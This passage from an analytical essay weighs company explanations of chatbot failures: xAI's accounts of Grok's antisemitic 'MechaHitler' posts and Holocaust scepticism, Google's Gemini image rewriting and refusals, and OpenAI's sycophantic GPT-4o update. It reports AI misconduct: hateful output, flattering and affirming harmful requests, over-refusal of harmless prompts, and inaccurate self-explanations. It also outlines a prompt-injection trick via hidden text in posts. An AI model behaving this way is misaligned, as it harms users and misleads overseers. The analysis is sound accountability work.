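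It is harder to judge whether the company wanted the change, partly because it is unclear whose wishes count as the company's. In both February and May, the instruction favoured the personal interests or opinions of Elon Musk, who controls xAI. That is a reason for suspicion, but it isn't evidence that he gave an order. An employee eager to please him would have had the same motive. The bypassed review doesn't settle the question either, since a senior person can tell an engineer to skip it.

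The quick reversal shows that xAI didn't want the result, but it may still have wanted Grok to take the claim seriously when someone asked about South Africa. If Golbeck was right that the response came up more often than intended, the mistake was its frequency, and a more careful edit might have gone unnoticed. Outsiders can't currently test xAI's account. xAI could change that without naming anyone by publishing the altered text, the approvals the change lacked and the seniority of the person who made it.

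### The Holocaust answer

On 15 May, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok gave the accepted figure of about six million, but added that it was "sceptical of these figures without primary evidence" because numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". A vast amount of primary evidence exists, including the Nazis' own records. Grok also condemned the genocide and called the scale of the tragedy undeniable.

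Grok's explanation the next day was that "an unauthorized change to my programming on May 14" had made it question mainstream narratives, according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial*. Replies quoted by The Independent gave the cause as a "programming error" and "a rogue employee's action". Futurism found that Grok's output elsewhere defended the answer as "nuanced, not skeptical".

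Several readers took this for xAI's own explanation. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* says that the company attributed the answer to the earlier change. The headline of Kassam (2025), *Musk's AI firm blames error for its Holocaust scepticism*, also presents the explanation as the company's, but her article attributes the words to the chatbot. On 19 May The Decoder wrote that xAI had not clarified whether the answer and the earlier change were connected. Grok was therefore probably the only party to make the link. It could not determine what had caused its answer, and could have picked up the explanation from xAI's statement the night before.

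The modification could still have caused the Holocaust answer. The text Grok gave Tufekci reportedly included an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives in general, and The Decoder suggested that Grok might have extended this to the Holocaust. But the replies about South Africa had stopped, or nearly stopped, by Thursday. If xAI had removed the whole modification by then, it cannot have caused an answer given afterwards. xAI gave the time of the change to the minute but apparently not the time of its reversal, so outsiders can't tell whether Grok gave the Holocaust answer before or after the reversal.

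Another, simpler possible explanation is the ordinary prompt that xAI published that week. It included the line "You are extremely skeptical" and an instruction not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". If those lines were already in force on Thursday, they could have led Grok to express the same doubt about the Holocaust without any rogue edit. By 21 May Grok was answering questions on the subject from mainstream academic sources, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, because xAI may have made other changes or the original answer may have been rare. xAI could test both explanations by trying to reproduce the answer with the ordinary prompt and with the altered one.

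### Published prompts and other promises

xAI announced three remedies in its May statement. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could review them. It would add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems its automated systems had missed.

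xAI published the prompts on GitHub within days, as it had promised, and its page there still lists a public collection of them for both the Grok assistant and the bot on X. The other two promises concern internal arrangements, which outsiders can judge only by results, and Futurism pointed out that no regulator could make sure xAI followed through. Platformer welcomed the publication of the prompts "if the company sticks with it", but noted that xAI had just missed its own deadline for a finished safety framework.

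Publishing prompts lets outsiders do the timing check, and it did help people notice changes. In early July, users objected to a new instruction to assume that media viewpoints were biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*). But the public copy is useful only if it matches the prompt Grok receives. xAI updated the copy by hand, and Willison found that it had never included a line the company blamed for the antisemitic posts later that month.

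Publishing every prompt would still not reveal other ways of changing a chatbot. In April, The Decoder found that Grok would no longer name Musk or Trump as the biggest spreader of misinformation, however its reporter phrased the question. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that the company had adjusted the model or its outputs instead. The shift appeared in both Grok 2 and Grok 3, so something the two shared, such as the search results they used, is at least as likely a cause as retraining. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when somebody asked for openness about these other controls as well.

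Stricter review addresses the cause xAI named, an employee changing the prompt without permission, but it does not protect against a bad instruction that the company approves. xAI could also reasonably have introduced it in February, when the company knew that an unapproved line had already reached users. The recurrence in May counts against Babuschkin's assurance that the system was working. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that by July xAI was again removing an instruction from Grok's prompt after an outcry.

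## Faulty code: Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025

On Tuesday 8 July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. xAI eventually blamed faulty code, which it said had added retired instructions to Grok's intended ones. The company described this prompt change as unintended, after blaming an unapproved one in May. Because xAI published the text of the instructions and the time they took effect, outsiders can check far more of this account than of its earlier ones.

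### The week of the incident

In June Grok wrote that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR reported that Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised changes. On 21 June he asked X users for politically incorrect facts that xAI could use in training. Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Covid vaccines had caused millions of deaths. On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference, but gave no details.

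xAI also revised Grok's published system prompt at about this time. NPR dates the revision to Sunday 6 July, while Lucas Hansen of the non-profit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that it happened on Monday. The new text told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them.

The worst posts came on Tuesday. A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok pointed to the surname and wrote "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme about Jewish names. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with "this problem", Grok chose Hitler. It later said that Hitler would round people up and send them to camps. Senators and representatives from both parties wrote in the U.S.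 Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that Grok had repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

The main events were as follows, in Pacific time:

| Date in July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces an improved Grok |
| 6 July | Grok posts about Jewish film executives |
| 6 or 7 July | xAI revises the published system prompt |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | The code change that xAI later blamed takes effect |
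| 8 July, morning | xAI notices the bad replies |
| 8 July, 3:13 p.m. | xAI disables the bot on X |
| 8 July, about 4 p.m. | xAI issues its first statement |
| 9 July | Musk says that Grok was too compliant, and xAI launches Grok 4 |
| Night of 11–12 July | xAI blames the code change |
| 15 July | xAI explains two faults in Grok 4 |

xAI had planned the launch of Grok 4 before the incident. The bot that praised Hitler ran on the older Grok 3.

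### Training, users and code

xAI's first statement promised a filter against hate speech but gave no cause. It did mention training. The company wrote that it was "training only truth-seeking" and that feedback from users helped it "update the model where training could be improved", as CBS News quoted it. That would be an odd remedy if the model had nothing to do with the problem. About an hour earlier, Grok had called its posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". That also blames a model, but a chatbot's account of its own faults is no better as evidence here than it was in May.

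On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated", blaming both users and the chatbot. He later wrote that "a system prompt regression" had allowed people to manipulate it, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*. A regression is a software fault in which a change breaks something that used to work, so this was already close to the explanation his company gave at the end of the week.

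In that final account, xAI (2025) wrote that the update to its upstream code had triggered an unintended action, which appended 11 "deprecated" instructions to those Grok normally received. xAI blamed three of them:

- Grok should speak bluntly and not worry about offending "people who are politically correct".
- Grok should work out a post's tone, context and language, and match them in its reply.
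- Grok should answer as a person would and "keep it engaging", without repeating what the post had already said.

xAI described three effects but didn't match each to a single line. The instructions had led Grok to ignore its core values in some circumstances in order to engage the user, which sounds like the work of the third line and perhaps the first. They had also led it to reinforce leanings that users had already introduced, including hate speech earlier in the thread. xAI tied only the last effect to a particular instruction: the line about tone had made Grok put consistency with earlier posts ahead of answering responsibly or refusing.

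xAI's explanation still put some of the blame on users. The company said it had disabled the bot because of "increased abusive usage", and that the retired code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts". Private Eye summed this up as "garbage in, garbage out". Since xAI owned X, it was partly blaming material on its own platform.

### xAI's ablations

xAI said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" to find which instructions caused the behaviour. In an ablation, engineers remove one part of a system to see what changes. xAI said it then deleted the appended set of instructions and tested Grok on simulations of the posts and threads that had gone wrong. If so, it carried out the reproduction check that Microsoft never reported for Tay or Bing.

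This was the most specific and testable account xAI had given. In May the company had confirmed a change without giving its wording, but in July it printed all 11 lines. If its explanation is right, the behaviour should have started after 11 p.m. on 7 July and appeared only in the bot on X, and it should return if someone restores the three lines. The times xAI gave are at least consistent with each other, since 11 p.m. to 3:13 p.m. is a little over the 16 hours it reported.

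xAI did not report, however, how many times it ran each test, how often Grok produced hateful text with and without each line, or whether any one line was enough. These details matter because ablation can mislead when engineers delete only one line at a time. If two instructions could each produce the behaviour alone, removing either would make no difference, and the engineers would wrongly clear both. They would have to test combinations of lines, and xAI didn't say whether it had.

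Anyone who wants to repeat the experiment also needs the exact wording of Grok's instructions. xAI says they included the phrase "follow the tone and context", but that phrase appears nowhere in the list it printed. Even this small discrepancy could matter, because small differences in wording changed Copilot's replies in 2024.

The remedies provide little further evidence, because any of them could have kept the praise of Hitler from coming back. Within about a day, xAI had deleted the appended lines, removed the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt, added a filter and launched a new model.

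### Antisemitic replies on 6 July

Some antisemitic replies appeared before the code change. A user had posted that watching films becomes almost impossible "once you know", without saying what. Another user asked Grok, "once I know what?" Grok listed "anti-white stereotypes", "forced diversity" and other supposed propaganda in Hollywood. When someone asked whether a particular group was behind this, without mentioning Jews, Grok replied that Jewish executives "still dominate leadership" in the major studios, and that critics thought this had filled films with progressive ideologies.

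MobileSyrup (2025) embedded several of these posts, which show their dates. The answer about what users would "know" is from 6 July, as is another reply in which Grok passed on a theory of "intentional cultural subversion" by Jewish film leaders. The change that xAI blamed came 23 hours after 6 July ended in California, so the appended instructions can't have caused these replies.

xAI's explanation fits Grok's behaviour on 8 July better than its behaviour before then. On 6 July Grok presented antisemitic ideas as the views of critics and theorists, and two days later it recommended Hitler in its own voice. xAI's statement was explicitly about 8 July, and a sharp change for the worse that day would be expected if its explanation were correct. But a reader of the apology would wrongly assume that Grok had been working properly until late on 7 July.

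Grok had apparently changed since June, when it gave a more careful answer on the same subject. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's truth seeking Grok AI peddles conspiracy theories* quotes its June statement that claims of Jewish control "are tied to antisemitic myths". One possible cause is whatever xAI improved by 4 July. Another is the revised prompt, but if Hansen's Monday date is right, that also came too late to explain the change. The comparison rests on a handful of replies, so the difference could also be partly chance, or a result of how users worded their questions.

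In their letter to xAI, members of Congress asked about this earlier period. They treated the 4 July update as the source of the trouble, and asked whether the company had tested it in the usual way and had seen any signs of antisemitism beforehand. xAI had said that it normally tests the bot's prompt against a range of simulated X users before release, but it did not explain how a change that added 11 instructions had got past those tests.

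### Who brought up the surname

NPR's account of the Steinberg thread suggests that Grok sometimes introduced antisemitism into a thread rather than repeating what users had posted. Grok claimed to recognise a woman in a screenshot, tagged an account with that surname and called its owner a "radical leftist". It then drew attention to the surname. When users asked what it meant, Grok replied that the name was Ashkenazi Jewish and added a series of stereotypes. It also seems to have misidentified the woman, since NPR found what looked like the same video on TikTok from as early as 2021.

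The Steinberg account had already made the thread unpleasant by insulting dead children, but its post was not about Jews. According to NPR, it was Grok that treated the name as significant. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) likewise reported that Grok sometimes produced such replies unprompted.

This is evidence that the instruction to reflect the tone and context of a post doesn't fully explain Grok's response. Grok could have picked up hostility from the thread, but it can't have copied antisemitism that wasn't there. The case isn't evidence against the other two instructions, because a model instructed to be engaging even if it offends people could produce antisemitism without an example to copy, provided it had learned antisemitic material elsewhere.

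A screenshot may not show everything Grok read, though. In February 2025 Willison described a trick by Fabian Stelzer, who posted a made-up word on X together with an instruction in decorative characters. Grok 3 searched X when writing replies, so whenever somebody used that word, it found the post and followed the instruction. A hostile user could in principle have planted antisemitic instructions in the same way, but there is no sign that anyone did so in the Steinberg case.

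Mirroring better explains how the replies got worse. Once Grok had posted about the surname, its own words were part of the thread whose tone it was supposed to reflect. CBS News reported that Grok wrote several times that it had been wrong about Steinberg but continued to make antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation. Neo-Nazi accounts also pushed it into recommending a second Holocaust. These replies fit xAI's claim that the instructions reinforced leanings already present in a thread.

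### The deleted line and the missing lines

Most people first blamed the "politically incorrect" line, because xAI had added it to the published prompt just before the incident and deleted it on 8 July. Two days later, Willison's best guess was that this line and the one about biased media had caused the problem. xAI blamed neither line. The published line has since been confused with the appended one, which has similar wording. The Decoder wrote that the retired instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements. That is what the published line said, while the appended one was about offending people who are politically correct.

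The two lines also give different instructions. The published line allowed Grok to make unpopular claims if it could support them, while the appended line was about Grok's attitude towards a group of people and set no standard of evidence.

The timing supports xAI's decision to blame the code change rather than the published prompt line. The line was in place for between a few hours and two days before the code change, and the replies from that period were much milder than those of 8 July. xAI also restored a version of the line, which The Decoder found in the revised prompts after the apology, now with a demand for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". If the line had been enough to make Grok praise Hitler, the praise should have returned with it. Nothing on the scale of 8 July seems to have followed, although the new filter might have hidden a recurrence.

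That doesn't rule out a joint effect. Both lines were in the prompt on 8 July, and xAI didn't report whether Grok would have behaved as badly with the appended lines alone.

Willison found that the line about offending people had never appeared in xAI's public GitHub repository. Gruber (2025), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, noted that after May, xAI had asked the public to trust it mainly because it would publish every change, but he wrote that "they don't publish all of them."

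The mismatch is embarrassing for xAI, but it doesn't contradict the explanation. If code added the lines by accident, nobody at the company would have known to publish them. If xAI had retired them before it opened the repository in May, the history wouldn't contain them either. One of the 11 lines was an instruction not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", which also appeared in the prompt that xAI published in May, so at least part of the appended text does look like an older version of Grok's instructions.

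The repository would look the same, however, if xAI had been using the other lines all along without publishing them, so outsiders can't tell which happened. Willison recommended that xAI update the repository automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. That would help only if each update included the complete text that the model received, because an automatic copy of the intended prompt would also have missed the appended lines.

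### "Independent of the underlying language model"

Some evidence supports the narrower reading of this phrase, that engineers had not altered the network. xAI said the incident had affected no other service that used its models, and people who tried the private version of Grok at the time found it behaving normally. If the private version and the bot on X used the same network, which nobody outside xAI has confirmed, the difference in behavior must have come from the layers around it.

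The broader reading, that the network contributed nothing, is much harder to accept. Willison quoted the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it "very credulous" to blame a change to the system prompt, because such a change couldn't push other models into racism, Nazism and rape fantasies. Willison added that even if the prompt had triggered the behaviour, this suggested xAI was much laxer about model safety than other companies. Bicking overstated his case, since people have got many models to produce hateful text with enough effort. But none of the lines that xAI blamed mentions Jews, Hitler or violence. That content must have come from Grok's training or from what it read on X, and Grok didn't suppress it.

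Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, made a similar argument in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*. He said he would prevent hateful answers in post-training, or with a separate program that detects them, rather than with a line in a system prompt. Relying on a prompt, he said, would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He thought a change in training was a more likely cause than the prompt. Messing spoke before xAI published the appended lines, and was discussing the deleted "politically incorrect" line. His point about where the safeguards belong applies to both, but his guess about the cause is harder to apply to the appended lines, because a training change on 4 July would fit the replies about Hollywood but wouldn't explain why Grok became so much worse on the 8th.

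Other specialists gave more weight to the instructions. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. He thought the new instructions had encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic text from its training data. Hall's explanation, which involves both the prompt and the training data, is probably the most plausible of these.

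In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read also thought it likely that a badly phrased prompt and changes in training had both played a part. He suggested a further cause, that Grok was trying hard to be like Musk. One reply from 6 July fits this idea. When a user asked about Musk's links to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok answered as if it were Musk, writing in the first person that it had once briefly visited Epstein's home. It later called this a "phrasing error". But imitating Musk doesn't by itself explain praise of Hitler, and a single reply is weak evidence for a theory about the model.

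Musk's own posts also fit poorly with the idea that the model was uninvolved. Private Eye reported that after the incident he wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both the progressive answers he disliked and "mechahitler". On 13 July, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he complained that "The right doesn't write very much!" and that there was "not much in the middle". He seems to have meant the text available for training. If so, he was describing a model that tends towards one extreme or the other unless his engineers steer it between them, and deleting the faulty code wouldn't remove that tendency.

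### What Grok 4 searched for

Grok 4 soon showed faults that xAI did trace to the model, including searching X for Musk's views. When Willison asked for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, Grok 4 searched for what Musk had written about Israel, Palestine, Gaza and Hamas. The Decoder reported that several other users had reproduced the behaviour.

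Grok 4 didn't look up Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango. If users asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, it cited a range of sources and compared the arguments in a table. The published system prompt contained no instruction to look up Musk's views. Willison thought the behaviour probably arose because Grok could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, and so used his opinions to guide its own answers. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, and had by then announced a forthcoming fix to the underlying model.

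The other fault concerned Grok's name. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Willison (2025), Grok 4 has no surname, so when asked for one it searched the internet, found a viral meme about the incident of 8 July and replied that its surname was "MechaHitler". Grok 4 was a new model, and xAI had deleted the faulty code a week earlier. The cause was evidently different, because Grok was not praising anybody but reporting what it had found, and it mistook a joke about its predecessor for its own name. But the episode shows that the same embarrassing word could reach the public without any of the three instructions.

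xAI dealt with both faults first by changing the prompt. It told Grok that its answers must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. It also told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. These changes illustrate a weakness in reasoning from a repair to a cause. If Grok stopped searching for Musk's views after xAI edited the prompt, an outsider might have concluded that the prompt had been at fault, but the company itself had said that the model needed fixing.

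### Replaying Grok's old prompts

The New York Times came closest to an independent reproduction. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They used xAI's developer interface, which let them supply their own system prompt, and entered the prompts xAI had published on different dates to approximate how Grok had behaved under each one.

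Grok's answers changed considerably with its prompt. When the reporters used the prompt of 16 May and asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". With the prompt of early July, which allowed politically incorrect claims, it answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". With the prompt of 8 July, it wrote that the number of genders was "potentially infinite", but with that of 11 July, it wrote that there were only two.

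By 11 July the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, mainly those about government and the economy. About a third of its answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage reproduced in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Very few stayed where they were. xAI also sold businesses a version without these instructions, which answered the same questions much more neutrally.

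These results support the kind of explanation that xAI gave. A few general sentences changed what Grok wrote on dozens of subjects they didn't mention, so 11 more could plausibly have affected what it wrote about Jews. The movement to the left, which Musk presumably didn't want, suggests that the effect of an instruction depends on what the model has already learned about each subject. A company that changes a prompt may therefore also get changes it didn't intend.

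The replay used the prompts that xAI had published, which did not include the blamed lines, so it did not test what happened on 8 July. A question from a political survey is also very different from a thread full of insults, and shifting an answer about taxes to the right is a much smaller change than getting a model to recommend genocide.

### Grok compared with other chatbots

To find out how much the model contributed, someone would have to give the same instructions and threads to Grok 3 and to other companies' models. Nobody appears to have published such a test of the lines xAI named, although xAI had made them public.

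In July 2025, CNN's Hadas Gold paid for upgraded versions of Grok, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT and tried to make them produce antisemitic remarks. Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment* reports that she succeeded with Grok, though "it took some trying". Her experiment shows that Grok could write such material when a user asked for it directly, and if xAI was right that only the bot on X had received the faulty instructions, Grok did this without them. But a model that complies with a persistent request may not make similar remarks about a stranger's surname unprompted.

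In January 2026 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, published a broader comparison of six models. It tested them with survey questions, longer conversations, documents and images containing antisemitic or extremist ideas, and scored each on whether it could "detect and educate against harmful or false theories". Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL said Elon Musk was the Henry Ford* reports that Grok came last, behind models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

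The ADL measured how well a chatbot argues against antisemitism, not how often it produces antisemitic content unprompted. A model could score badly because it summarised a hateful document without criticism, which is a much milder failure than those of 8 July. Gizmodo also objected that the testers had included anti-Zionist ideas alongside antisemitic ones, which it said are not the same. The results came half a year after the incident, when xAI had already changed its models and prompts. They still suggest that Grok's weakness in this area outlasted the faulty code.

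The evidence so far partly supports xAI's account. The appended instructions probably set off the worst of the posts on 8 July, although the only direct evidence is an experiment whose results xAI hasn't released. The instructions cannot explain the replies of 6 July. There is also no good reason to believe that the model played no part. xAI could test that claim by running its saved threads, with the same 11 lines, on another company's model.

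## Training and tuning: Gemini's images in 2024 and ChatGPT's flattery in 2025

In February 2024 Google said that its tuning had led its Gemini chatbot to draw historically false pictures. In spring 2025 OpenAI said that its training had made ChatGPT flatter people. Neither company blamed users, a rogue employee or faulty code. Both admitted that their own shaping of the system had not worked as intended, which is a bigger concession than Microsoft made over Tay, or than xAI made when it denied that Grok's model was at fault.

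### False pictures and refusals

In early February 2024, Google added a tool for making pictures of people to the Gemini app, formerly called Bard, using a separate image model, Imagen 2. Within three weeks users were posting pictures of racially diverse Nazis and medieval British kings. Albergotti (2024), in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*, reported that Gemini had also put women or people of colour in pictures of Vikings and the Pope, and had sometimes declined to depict white people. Google paused the generation of all images of people on 22 February.

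The next day Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also, he wrote, become "way more cautious than we intended" over time, so it treated some harmless requests as sensitive and refused them.

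The tuning explains the false pictures well. Raghavan said that someone who asks for football players, or a person walking a dog, may want to see various kinds of people, since Google's users live all over the world. If Google had tuned Gemini to show such variety for every request, errors should appear when the user doesn't specify a race or sex but the historical record does show one, as with Vikings, popes and German soldiers of 1943. This tuning doesn't explain why Gemini would refuse an explicit request for a white person, so Raghavan also had to cite the model's excess caution.

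Raghavan was much vaguer about the caution. A trained network becomes more cautious after release only if somebody retrains it, replaces it or changes the instructions and filters around it. He didn't say whether Google had done any of these in the three weeks the tool was public, or whether "over time" meant the months of development. He also didn't say which model he meant, though he had just described the app as separate from "our underlying AI models".

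Near the end he added that all language models sometimes get things wrong. That is true, but it hardly applies here, because nearly all these pictures erred in the same direction, and chance errors would have varied.

### Tuning or rewriting

"Tuning" usually means further training, but most outsiders thought Gemini was changing people's requests. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reported that the system seemed to insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" into a request before sending it to the image model. Users didn't see the new wording. OpenAI had introduced this technique in July 2022, after its DALL-E 2 image generator had usually drawn chief executives as white men. Ars Technica had noticed something similar in Meta's image generator in December 2023.

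The early evidence that Gemini did this was indirect. Someone on X claimed to have got Gemini to describe the process, but a chatbot's account of its own workings is weak evidence, as Grok's contradictory answers about its instructions showed. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* conceded that nobody outside Google knew for certain, though it found "pretty strong hints" in the pictures. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, then told a conference that a "well-intended" feature had been applied "too bluntly", according to Mobile World Live. His wording fits a separate component better than a trained tendency, but he may have been speaking loosely.

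*Google's Culture of Fear*, by Solana, gives the most detailed description, citing people close to the project. According to Solana, Gemini passed each image request to a smaller language model used only to rewrite it. A request for an auto mechanic might become several requests, for an Asian mechanic, a Black woman with a wrench and a Native American in a hard hat. The image model then drew what the new text described. Google had trained the rewriting model with LoRA, which takes less computing because it adjusts a small set of added numbers instead of the whole network. The training examples came from a third model, which had been given several pages of instructions on diversity.

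Solana's sources are anonymous and his article is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies, so there is reason for caution about his account of people's motives. His technical description is more believable because it is specific and matches what others had inferred. If it is right, Raghavan's reference to tuning was accurate but incomplete, because it left out that the tuned model rewrote requests.

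A rewriting step is quicker to repair than a trained image model. Engineers can bypass the step in minutes by sending the user's own words to the image model, or they could tell it to leave historical subjects alone, as Ars Technica suggested. If Google had instead trained the image model to vary people's appearance, it would have had to retrain the model and then check that nothing else had changed.

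If the rewritten prompt specified an Asian Viking, the image model, Imagen 2, followed its prompt, and the false picture is not evidence of a fault in the model. Imagen 2's own weakness was probably too little diversity. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* explains that companies rewrite requests partly to make up for a lack of diversity in the training data. Switching off the rewriting would therefore have stopped the images of racially diverse Nazis, but might have brought back the tendency to show chief executives as white. Brookings (2024) leaves open whether changing prompts will be enough to correct such biases, or whether developers will have to address the data.

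Google could separate these causes by running the same few hundred requests through Imagen 2 with and without the rewriting, but it has not published such a comparison.

### Why Google released it

On 27 February Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable". In the memo, as quoted by Michigan Public (2024), he promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, better launch processes and more testing. Those remedies concern how Google approves a product and don't explain what in Gemini had produced the pictures.

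Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company had "definitely messed up", and that this was "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*). Poor testing can explain why Google released a faulty tool, but not why the tool was faulty, which Raghavan's post tried to explain. Solana's sources dispute that poor testing explains even the release, saying that people had warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before the launch. If they are right, Google's mistake was to release the tool despite knowing of the fault.

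Brin's other admission went further than Raghavan's. He said Google didn't know why its model "leans left in many cases" and hadn't intended it to. He added that other companies' text models would do the same if people tested them deeply. A step that rewrites image requests can't explain the politics of written answers. Brin also said Gemini should already be "at least 80% better" on the test cases Google had covered. He didn't say what those cases were, and users couldn't have checked the pictures because Google had switched off images of people.

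Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024) quotes Hassabis's hope of restoring the feature in the "next couple of weeks, few weeks", but it took six months. In August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that images of people would return, at first only for paying users and in English. Google had replaced the Imagen 2 model with Imagen 3 and improved its test sets and its red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. The tool would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of minors. Li's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* reports that some free users got the feature several months later.

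Engineers could have fixed the rewriting by editing an instruction, yet the feature took six months to return, so the rewriting may not have been the whole problem. But Google had promised extensive testing after a public humiliation, which could also explain the delay. Google changed the model, the tests and the rules before the feature came back, so we can't tell from the improvement which of these changes mattered.

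The evidence supports Raghavan's explanation of the false pictures, if "tuning" covers any deliberate push for variety. Outsiders can't test his explanation of the refusals, because he didn't say what had changed.

### ChatGPT's flattery

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising everything they wrote. It told one person, who was joking, that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

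Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, for instance by exploiting the quirks of the people who rate its answers. Sycophancy can therefore do more harm than compliments alone. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

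By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the update was a failure. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. An outsider who saw ChatGPT improve on Monday morning might reasonably have blamed the old prompt.

OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It listed planned improvements, but didn't say what had changed in training, whether anyone had noticed the problem before release, or why it had gone ahead. Willison called the post "relatively thin". He was delighted with the much longer one that OpenAI published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and compared it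 to a good engineering report on a service failure.

### How thumbs-up ratings can reward flattery

The May post describes how OpenAI updates a model. In post-training, engineers first train the model on examples of ideal answers, then use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score each answer, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and their relative weights determine what the model learns.

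The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people rate an answer soon after reading it. Someone whose business plan ChatGPT has just praised may give a thumbs-up, and is unlikely to withdraw it if the business later fails.

OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Let P be an answer's score on the primary signal, U its score from users' ratings, and w the share of the total reward that comes from users. Then the total reward R is

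R = (1 − w) × P + w × U

As a made-up example, suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.9 with users.

| Share of reward from users' ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20 per cent | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40 per cent | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The primary signal gives the candid answer the same score in every row. That answer's advantage shrinks only because the primary signal counts for less, and once users' ratings make up more than a third of the reward, the flattering answer gets the higher total. Over many rounds, training would then favour flattery, even though nobody had decided to reward it.

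The example also shows why testing each change separately may miss the problem. Suppose two changes each move 20 per cent of the reward towards something that favours agreeable answers. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores higher than the agreeable one, but with both it scores lower. OpenAI reported much the same pattern. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself.

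OpenAI qualified its explanation, calling it an "early assessment" and writing that each change "may have played a part". It also said it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. It did not publish the weights or any measurements. Its engineers normally test adjustments separately before combining them, so if they had kept those separate versions, they could have tried to reproduce the flattery by asking each one the same questions and counting the flattering answers.

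### Tests that favoured the update

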